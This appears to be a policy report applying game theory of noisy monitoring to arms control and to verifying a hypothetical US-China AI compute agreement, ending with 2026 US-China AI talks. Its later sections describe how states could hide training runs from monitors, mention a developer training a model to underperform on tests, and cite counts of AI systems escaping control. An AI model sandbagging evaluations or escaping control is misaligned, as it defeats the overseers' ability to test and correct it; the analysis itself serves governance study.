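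The long-run average is 2.25 however rare the mistakes are, as long as they happen at all. Rarer mistakes delay the first feud but also make each feud last longer, because only another mistake can end it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

The result is worse if states only mistake cooperation for defection, never the reverse. After the second mistake, both defect permanently and get 1 point a round. Herrera and Kydd (2023) focus on these errors in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, and consider them more damaging. In arms control, states often miss violations too, but an agreement can hardly rely on missed violations to end its feuds.

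### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy was a generous version of tit for tat that always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a fixed share of defections, chosen at random.

A can forgive at most one defection in three without making cheating profitable for B. If B defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If A retaliates in the next round, B gets 0 points instead of 3, a loss of 3. A must therefore retaliate at least two-thirds of the time to keep B from gaining by cheating. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same rate of forgiveness for generous tit for tat.

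When two such players meet, a misread move leads to two defections on average before one of them forgives. If each misreads 1% of the other's moves, both average about 2.98 points, compared with 2.25 under strict tit for tat.

Molander argued that a player could be generous without risking exploitation, and B indeed cannot gain by cheating. But at a forgiveness rate of one in three, B also loses nothing by defecting every other round. It still averages 3 points, while A drops to about 2.17. A cautious state would forgive less often. If A forgave one defection in five, B would lose 0.4 points with each deliberate defection, but the average misreading would set off four defections instead of two.

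Under contrite tit for tat, each state keeps track of who is in good standing. A state loses its good standing if it defects without provocation, and regains it by cooperating while the other side punishes it. If B defects by accident, A retaliates in the next round while B cooperates, and both cooperate in the round after that. Contrition preserves the full deterrent because every deliberate defection still brings retaliation.

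Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in a tournament that generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise, while contrition did better once the others had adapted. But they studied errors in carrying out a choice, where a state that means to cooperate defects by accident. Both sides can then see the defection, and the state that made the error knows it should make amends.

If A has only misread B's move, neither state knows this. A thinks B has lost its good standing and retaliates. B knows it cooperated, so it regards the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Each believes throughout that it has done nothing wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues showed that two contrite players then fall into the same feud as two players of ordinary tit for tat.

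Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, distinguished problems of control, such as a ministry that disobeys its orders, from problems of interpretation. A dispute can involve both, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people. The United States said that it had used an outdated map and apologised, but many people in China never believed that the bombing was a mistake.

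Moscow ended the Krasnoyarsk dispute with something like contrition, admitting the violation and dismantling the radar without getting anything in return. Contrition could not have helped after the 1997 tremor under the Kara Sea, because Russia had no test to apologise for. It is hard for other states to tell an innocent state that has been misread from a guilty one that denies cheating.

### Cooperating without agreeing about the past

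Herrera and Kydd designed a strategy, called Don't Look Back in Anger, that can restore cooperation even when each side blames the other. A side using it retaliates if the other exploits it, but returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, or when it sees that it defected alone and the other side then did the same. In the feud in the table, A would see this after round 4 and cooperate in round 5, and so would B.

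Herrera and Kydd tested nine strategies in a computer tournament, with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a 10% chance of each type of error, two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points, barely more than they would have got from constant defection. Two players of Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. When Herrera and Kydd let successful strategies spread over 1,000 generations, Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common at most error rates.

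A player who always defected could exploit this forgiveness, averaging 3.18 points to Don't Look Back in Anger's 1.67. The strategy still won because habitual defectors became rare, and a government cannot assume that its rival belongs to such a forgiving population. Mutual cooperation also scored far more than mutual defection, which favoured strategies that return to cooperation quickly.

Experiments with people support the case against strict reciprocity. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner played strict tit for tat, and they concluded that generosity overcame this effect.

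Herrera and Kydd use the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as a real case. Chinese leaders believed, or claimed to believe, that the West had organised the protests to overthrow them. The American government regarded the protests as peaceful and imposed sanctions. Neither side accepted the other's account, but in 1994 President Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on human rights, and trade kept growing. The case shows that states can resume cooperation without agreeing about who was to blame. It is less encouraging for arms control, because American companies had a strong interest in trade with China, and the American ban on arms sales remained.

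### Punishing alarms that both sides know are false

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter found a different solution while studying cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less to keep prices high, but each can secretly produce more, and the others see only the market price. A low price may mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. In the paper's model, the firms follow a trigger strategy. When the price falls below an agreed level, they all stop cooperating for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating.

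The same strategy can sustain an arms agreement if both sides see the same alarm. Let e be the chance of an alarm when neither side cheats, and q the chance when one side does. After an alarm, both sides defect for T periods. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. If d = 0.9, 10 points next period are worth 9 now.

To find out whether cheating pays, count every payoff as points above the 1 that each side gets during punishment. Cooperation is then worth 2 points a period, cheating on a cooperating partner is worth 4, and punishment is worth 0. Let V be the total value of being in the cooperative phase, including the future:

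V = 2 + d(1 − e)V + d × e × d^T × V

The first term is this period's payoff. The second is the value of continuing if there is no alarm, and the last is the value of resuming cooperation after T periods of punishment if there is one. Solving for V gives:

V = 2 ÷ (1 − d + d × e × (1 − d^T))

A state that cheats once gets 4 points instead of 2, but raises the chance of an alarm from e to q. An alarm costs it d(1 − d^T)V in future cooperation. Cheating therefore does not pay if:

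2 ≤ d(1 − d^T)(q − e)V

Substituting for V and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

(1 − d) ≤ d(1 − d^T)(q − 2e)

If a state cannot gain by cheating once, it cannot gain by cheating repeatedly, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to the cooperative phase. Neither side gains by ending the punishment early on its own, since a state that cooperates while the other defects gets 0 instead of 1.

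False alarms make the condition for cooperation harder to meet in two ways. They weaken the link between cheating and punishment, because an honest state may be punished anyway. They also make the agreement less valuable, so a state has less to lose by cheating. With these payoffs, cutting the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points encourages restraint as much as raising the detection rate by 20 points.

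The table shows the shortest punishment that works when d = 0.9 and q = 0.5.

| Chance of a false alarm (e) | Shortest punishment | Share of time spent in punishment | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 periods | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 4 periods | 17% | 2.67 |
| 0.10 | 5 periods | 33% | 2.33 |
| 0.15 | 8 periods | 55% | 1.91 |
| 0.20 | no length works | – | – |

Cooperation becomes impossible once the false alarm rate exceeds about 19%, even though an alarm is still more than twice as likely when a state cheats as when it complies. Well before the rate gets that high, the agreement is suspended most of the time.

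The only penalty under this strategy is the loss of the other side's restraint, so it deters only a state that values that restraint. Iklé's argument left out this penalty.

When both sides follow the trigger strategy, neither cheats, so every alarm is false and both know it. They punish each other anyway. Real governments would be tempted to meet after an alarm, agree that it was false and carry on cooperating, which would leave both better off. But if they expected to do this every time, each could cheat and rely on being excused, so the threat of punishment would no longer deter cheating.

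Talks after an alarm do less harm if they produce evidence. Suppose an inspection clears an innocent state two-thirds of the time and never clears a guilty one. The false alarm rate then falls from 15% to 5%, and the necessary punishment falls from eight periods to four. Even if the inspection also cleared some guilty states, reducing the detection rate from 50% to 30%, eight periods of punishment would still be enough, and the parties would punish each other far less often than without inspections.

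The economist David Pearce argued in 1992 that responding mildly to a wide range of suspicious signals usually makes cooperation less efficient than punishing severely after only the most telling ones (quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010). A wider range includes more signals that are weak evidence of cheating. For example, if acting on weaker signals raised the detection rate from 50% to 60% but the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the parties would need a punishment of five periods instead of four, and would impose it three times as often. Pearce's argument assumes that the parties can reliably end the punishment on schedule.

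### How much excess should a state tolerate?

George Downs and David Rocke applied trigger strategies to arms races in their 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*. A state can only estimate its rival's arsenal, so it must decide how large an apparent excess to tolerate before responding.

A hypothetical treaty limits each side to 1,000 warheads. Each side estimates the other's total once a year, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. If a state treats any estimate above 1,050 as an alarm, it detects a rival with 1,100 warheads 84% of the time, but it also gets a false alarm 16% of the time, or about once every six years. If it waits for an estimate above 1,100, it detects the same rival only half the time, but false alarms come about once in 44 years. With the payoffs used above and d = 0.9, a three-year punishment is just long enough to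 deter this violation at either threshold. The higher threshold is therefore better, because it punishes an honest rival far less often.

The rival could respond by building only 50 extra warheads, which would exceed the higher threshold just 16% of the time. A high threshold therefore makes sense only if small violations do little harm. Nitze's standard of military significance rested on this idea, while Reagan's demand for strict compliance was closer to the low threshold.

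### Judging each alarm on its merits

Governments usually look at the evidence and then decide whether to accuse a rival of cheating. They rarely commit to punishing every apparent violation. Game theorists model this as an inspection game between a state that may cheat and an observer that may accuse it. O'Neill's model is of this kind.

The sensor in the example of the two officials catches 80% of violations and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A state that cheats gains 5 points if the observer doesn't accuse it and loses 8 if the observer does. A state that complies loses 4 if the observer accuses it and otherwise gets 0. The observer considers a false accusation and a missed violation equally bad.

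The state would cheat if the observer ignored its alarms and comply if the observer acted on every one. But if the state always complied, every alarm would be false, and the observer would have no reason to accuse. The only stable outcome is therefore one in which both are unpredictable. The state cheats one time in nine, which makes an alarm equally likely to be true or false, and the observer accuses after half of its alarms.

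In 900 rounds, the state would cheat 100 times and set off 80 alarms. The 800 honest rounds would also produce 80 alarms. The observer would make 40 correct accusations and 40 false ones, and 60 violations would go unpunished. The result is better understood as a limit on how far each side can predict the other, since governments do not decide at random whether to cheat.

In this game, a heavier penalty for cheating lets the observer accuse less often, because each accusation deters more, but it does not reduce cheating. How often the state cheats depends on the sensor and on how the observer weighs false accusations against missed violations. If the observer considered a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation, cheating would rise from 11% to 20%. If false alarms instead fell from 10% to 5%, cheating would fall to about 6%. This favours ways of raising a suspicion that cause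 little embarrassment, such as a private question in a joint commission, because the observer will use them more often.

Under the trigger strategy, states commit to punishing every alarm. This can stop cheating entirely, but then all the punishments fall on innocent states. In the inspection game, the observer makes no such commitment and responds only when an alarm is believable. Some cheating therefore continues, because alarms would not be believable if no one ever cheated.

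### Do treaties resemble these games?

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, but states usually watch each other with their own satellites and sensors, so one may see an alarm that the other does not. If it retaliates, the other sees unprovoked cheating, as in the feud between contrite players. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, showed that two firms can sustain a cartel when each sees only a private, noisy signal, provided that the signal varies within a narrow enough range. Intelligence about a secret weapons programme may vary too widely for this result to apply. States can do better by sharing their evidence, as the American and Soviet governments did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. But a state that lets a rival see more may also expose secrets that make it easier to attack.

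Shared measurements also cannot settle disputes about wording, such as the one over the radar at Thule. Herrera and Kydd's strategies suit such disputes better than the trigger strategy because they do not require the two sides to agree about what happened.

Treaties also involve far fewer rounds than a computer tournament. A round has to be long enough for a state to cheat, for the other side to notice, and for a response to follow. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and Moscow agreed to give it up six years later, in 1989. If a round takes six years, the ABM Treaty, which lasted 30 years, had room for five. If a government discounts the future by 5% a year, d over six years is about 0.74. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.05, punishment would then have to last eight rounds, or 48 years. If the longer round gave the observer time to raise its detection rate to 90%, punishment would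 still have to last two rounds, or 12 years.

One advantage of having few rounds is that the players may never misread each other. If two tit-for-tat players each misread 1% of moves, they have a 55% chance of getting through 30 rounds without a mistake. The average payoff of 2.25 applies to a relationship that lasts much longer than most treaties.

In the models, punishment ends on schedule and has no lasting effects, but in arms control it may lead to new weapons that armies and companies want to keep. Suspending limits on missiles is harder to reverse than suspending trade benefits. After North Korea had reprocessed its spent fuel, it could not easily have returned to the 1994 freeze, because inspectors would no longer have known where all the plutonium was.

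Domestic politics makes the timing even harder. After Tiananmen, President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit the damage to relations with China, while Congress wanted harsher sanctions and passed laws that made them difficult to lift. Herrera and Kydd cite Downs and Rocke's 1995 work on trade agreements, in which domestic pressure sometimes outweighs the benefits of cooperation for a government. Short punishments suit such agreements because a partner that gives in to pressure this year may well cooperate next year. But the condition for restraint sets a minimum length for punishment, and a government that cannot keep punishing for that long will not deter deliberate cheating.

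Some states may prefer mutual restraint even to arming alone. They are then not in a prisoner's dilemma, but fear can still start an arms race between them. In Baliga and Sjöström (2004), *Arms Races and Negotiations*, almost every state prefers that nobody arms, but there is a small chance that a rival will arm whatever happens. The most nervous states arm to protect themselves against that chance. This makes arming more likely overall, so slightly less nervous states arm too. Under some conditions an arms race becomes certain. Such states need reassurance, and a punishment set off by a false alarm could confirm their fear of each other.

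The models fit worst when one successful act of cheating brings a very large gain. In the trigger example with 5% false alarms, cheating gained a state 2 points for one period, and four periods of punishment deterred it. If the gain were 5 points, punishment would have to last 19 periods. At 6 points, no length of punishment would deter cheating. A state that gained a decisive military advantage, from a missile shield or perhaps from advanced AI, might not have to fear punishment, because its rival could no longer impose any. The rival would have to detect the cheating early enough to stop it, so it would have a reason to act on weaker evidence and perhaps to use force.

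## Where would ambiguous evidence come from under an AI restraint agreement?

An AI restraint agreement would be hard to monitor because it would restrict computation. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what its chips are calculating. Unlike the radar at Krasnoyarsk, a finished calculation can't be demolished.

Suppose the United States and China each agree to declare every AI training run above a compute threshold before it starts, and to let the other monitor it. Daley chose a case like this because it is less demanding than a ban. Both countries keep developing AI, and each gets some warning of what the other is doing. A state that expected a lead in AI to be decisive would have little reason to join.

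Training creates an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Companies do both on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared several draft agreements and found proposed limits on a training run ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 40% of each chip's theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take 29 days. Monitors would have to detect the run within that time, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley writes that a system that detects the run only afterwards provides no warning.

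### What monitors could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts monitoring methods by how much help they need from the suspected state. National technical means need little or none, inspections need the state's permission, and some methods need special hardware. Access can often make up for missing technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

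Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment, which is hard to hide at a large data centre, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and hardware data. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats coloured streaks on the cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances as strong evidence that two buildings are working. The analysts estimate the site at 133 megawatts, with as much computing capacity as 151,000 H100 chips.

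Such estimates can change suddenly. On 30 June 2026 Epoch AI raised its figure for another site from the equivalent of 88,000 H100s to 199,000, because a third building had looked almost complete six weeks earlier. This was a sensible guess, and Epoch AI marked it as an estimate, but a government would need better evidence to accuse a rival of hiding 111,000 chips.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise, as figures collected by Koopmanschap and Barten show.

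| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite might see | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

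One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. If analysts screened 100,000 buildings to find one secret data centre, software that wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would give them about 1,000 false leads.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some drawing up to 500 MW. Normal grid readings do not prove compliance either, because a state might power a secret site without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

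Sales and factory records show who bought how many chips. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes using records from companies that supply other specialised equipment to data centres.

Evidence could also come from the chips themselves. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, because answers take longer to reach more distant servers. But someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the answer. Operators could log their chips' work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. The method cannot find chips that the operator never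 declared.

Most of the technology for verifying an AI restraint agreement is not ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### Missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched only about 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large ones.

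Suppose China declares its chips and American analysts find that the total is 100,000 short. The owners may have scrapped the missing chips, stored them, sold them abroad or miscounted them. The chips may also be in a secret data centre, where they could finish an undeclared training run in a month if they were as fast as H100s. An error of 0.5% in the world total would be enough to produce this gap.

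The incomplete declaration might itself be a violation, as with Iraq's missing bombs. Washington could then be right that China was in breach, even if nobody knew whether a secret data centre existed.

Smuggling adds another relatively innocent explanation. A Chinese company that bought American chips illegally might leave them out of its declaration to protect its suppliers from prosecution. Outsiders have no reliable count of these chips, so Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates the total by simulation, using indictments and press investigations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that many organisations run AI on their own premises, so cloud companies' customer records would not provide a reliable count either.

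New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could follow every new chip from these factories to a declared site. American officials would also need access to factories in China, where SMIC makes chips that would not appear in Taiwanese records. But tracking new chips would not help officials find chips that owners had hidden before the agreement began.

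### One data centre, many uses

Chips in a known location can still be used for undeclared work. Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that the same data centres may experiment on, train and run models, and Daley adds that they may also serve intelligence agencies and armed forces. Suppose a Chinese site with 100,000 H100s runs at full power for a month, and China has declared no training there for that period. The operator may be serving a popular chatbot or training a model above the threshold, and satellite images would look much the same in both cases.

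Inspectors with access to the network would have a better chance of telling training from running a chatbot, because chips usually exchange large amounts of data with one another during training, while a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify the work from outside measurements such as power use if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on that site's equipment.

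Inspectors could also check operators' records of how they used their chips. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out an undeclared run of that size. In a country with a million H100s, the operators together would have to account for more than 99%.

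Some computing time will always go unexplained, because chips fail, sit idle or run jobs that nobody logged properly. As the legal AI industry grows, a secret run becomes a smaller share of total computing time, and bad record-keeping can look like cheating.

### When are two runs really one?

An operator could also spread a run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that splitting a run will reduce its efficiency only slightly, so they want monitoring to cover small data centres too.

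American analysts might notice that four Chinese companies were each training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. These could be four legal projects by competitors, or parts of one project that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total and broke the agreement. Heavy network traffic between the sites would suggest a joint project, but companies also have innocent reasons to exchange data.

Even if both governments agreed on the facts, they could disagree about how the rule applied. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The buyer may simply have improved a product, or the companies may have planned from the start to divide the run. The agreement would have to define when successive training counts as one run, and the negotiators are unlikely to think of every arrangement. Washington might also be unable to tell whether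 the Chinese government had organised the project or the companies had evaded Beijing's rules as well.

### Practice that resembles ordinary use

Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Much of this work is generating and scoring attempts. This is inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* explains, and it needs much less communication between chips than other training does.

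An inspector could therefore confirm that a site was running only inference and still not know whether it was helping to train a model. The millions of answers its chips produced could have gone to customers or been used as practice attempts for training at another site. The inspector would have to trace where the answers went to find out.

The definition of training also matters here. A company might use 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model initially, 5 × 10^25 to generate practice attempts, and 2 × 10^25 to update the model. If the attempts count as training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company should have declared the run. If they do not, the total is 6 × 10^25 and the run was legal. An honest company and one trying to evade the rule could both read the definition in their own favour.

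One draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a separate, lower limit for further training of an existing model. But developers can also improve a model's performance without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking only the total training compute, or the division between training and inference, would be enough.

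### A model that looks too good

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as capable as an American one that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The company says it had nothing to declare because it used 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. It may have found a method six times as efficient, or it may have hidden most of the run.

A surprisingly capable model becomes weaker evidence of cheating as methods improve, because such models become more common even if everyone complies. A company could support its claim that a better method explains the model by showing inspectors the method, but the method might be its most valuable secret. Refusing would look suspicious, though an honest company would also have good reason to refuse.

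If the honest explanation is true, the agreement has another problem, because the threshold no longer reliably gives warning of dangerous capabilities, as it is meant to. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and its developer would not have to declare it. The United States would lose the warning it had bargained for without anyone breaking the rule.

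The parties could lower the threshold, but smaller runs need smaller sites, which are harder to identify. A run of 10^25 operations could take 1,000 H100s nine and a half months, and the building housing them might look like a supermarket from above. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would instead restrict research on better algorithms. Monitors would then rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, because satellite images would reveal little about a few people working on algorithms.

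Testing the models directly would avoid some of these difficulties, but the tests are still unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A poor score may mean that a model is weak or that the testers did not know how to bring out what it can do. It may also mean that the developer submitted a weaker model or trained this one to underperform. Secure hardware could help confirm that the testers had received the right model, but it could not confirm that their tests were adequate.

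### How much could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody was trying to hide them. If a state was hiding sites, monitors could not rule out secret ones with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 limit comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest a rough upper bound of a million chips, the number that might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records.

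The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing capacity China could secretly obtain under Plan A, the group's imagined agreement between the United States and China. Assuming that China had started diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments acted competently, the group was 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The group's median estimate of the secret project's capacity was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, though it says this figure does not yet account for detection.

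The estimate covers only unambiguous evidence, so it excludes cases in which American officials have grounds for suspicion but cannot prove anything. The chance that they would suspect cheating is therefore higher than the chance that they could make a convincing accusation.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) predicts that the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips. It then applies that figure to China's chips alone, although 1.5% of the world's chips is many more than 1.5% of China's. It estimates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, the United States would have years to investigate a suspicion. But the article acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects, and the agreement in Plan A would restrict much more than the one imagined here.

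None of these estimates covers false alarms, and the rate of false alarms will be hard to know until someone tests the same methods on many innocent sites.

### The optimistic case

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a skilled staff. Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event", and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. A state hiding one would have to deceive satellite analysts, chip suppliers, electricity companies and its own engineers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that even a run divided among many sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because inspecting one site could expose the others.

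Combining methods also reduces false alarms. Suppose a government has three independent sources, each of which detects 60% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. If it makes an accusation whenever any source raises an alarm, it catches 94% of violations but also accuses 14% of innocent parties. If it waits until at least two do, it catches 65% of violations and accuses fewer than 1% of innocent parties.

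The sources are unlikely to be fully independent. A small site is hard to spot in both satellite images and electricity records, so the two methods would often miss the same violations. A whistleblower is more valuable than another satellite because a whistleblower notices things that satellites don't. An engineer who knows what the chips are doing can often resolve a question that no outside measurement could.

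Inspectors inside the laboratories could do even more. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors move freely around leading AI companies and read their messages, work records and code. They could see whether the chips were training a model, who had ordered the work and how the company had reached its result. They would be less useful for finding a secret site run by people outside those companies, but they might notice if many of the best engineers left for unknown jobs.

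This proposal uses existing technology, so it is the best answer to the claim that governments must wait years before they can verify an agreement. Under it, each government would also let its main rival read the internal messages of its most important companies.

### Access and secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state will accept limits only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what the rival shows may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some amount of access reassures one side without endangering the other. If the United States needed to see at least 90% of China's computing records, and China considered it dangerous to show more than 60%, they might fail to reach an agreement even if both wanted one.

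Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which it makes may see valuable commercial processes. Daley places AI between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but an inspector who checks what it is running may learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power, which sites serve the armed forces and how a leading company trains its models.

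Better technology can ease this conflict by letting inspectors confirm, without seeing an operator's code or data, that it has obeyed the rule. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines methods based on human oversight, mathematical proofs and computing infrastructure. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

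Daley thinks better technology could also make the conflict worse. Even brief, regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A state supplying these reports also has to consider what a more powerful AI system could learn from them years later.

Fear of spying could start a vicious circle. A government that fears spying limits access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Daley bases the point about opponents on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete test ban could always assume that an underground cavity would hide a test perfectly, while supporters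 could stress how hard that would be.

Daley describes how the circle could work, but he does not estimate how strong each step is. If China closed ten sites to inspectors, Congress might respond by demanding access to five others. If each later reaction were also half the size of the one before, the dispute would level off at about twenty sites. It would get out of control only if the reactions did not shrink.

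More access can also help resolve these disputes. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, and the argument about Soviet yields mostly subsided. But those scientists needed only one number, the yield of the explosion. Inspectors checking whether a company had trained a model above the threshold would need to know how it had used its chips over several months, which is close to what its competitors would most like to know.

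## How have accusations about AI conduct been handled so far?

The United States and China have no binding agreement to restrain advanced AI, so neither can yet accuse the other of breaking one. They have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Since early 2025, officials and companies in the two countries have traded accusations about copied models, smuggled chips and functions hidden in hardware. These disputes concern contracts and national laws rather than promises between the governments, so they are an imperfect guide to how a treaty dispute would go. But they show what evidence accusers are willing to publish and how rarely independent parties check it.

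### An agreement to talk

Before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published a short account of what the leaders had decided.

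*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts, which nearly match. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another meeting due by the end of November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI". The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new name, but China's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference hardly matters while both governments mean AI in general, but it could matter in a treaty, where a government might argue that a rule about super intelligence did not cover an ordinary model.

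Neither account defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed for the article, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could produce many reports. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day.

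The same article retells a CNN report that shows why the two governments might need to talk quickly. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Huxiu suggests that the near miss prompted the incident channel, because CNN published the story two days before the negotiators met. Neither government has linked the two, and the summer's attacks by AI agents are an equally plausible cause.

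Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which grew out of their trade negotiations. On 10 November Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

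Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

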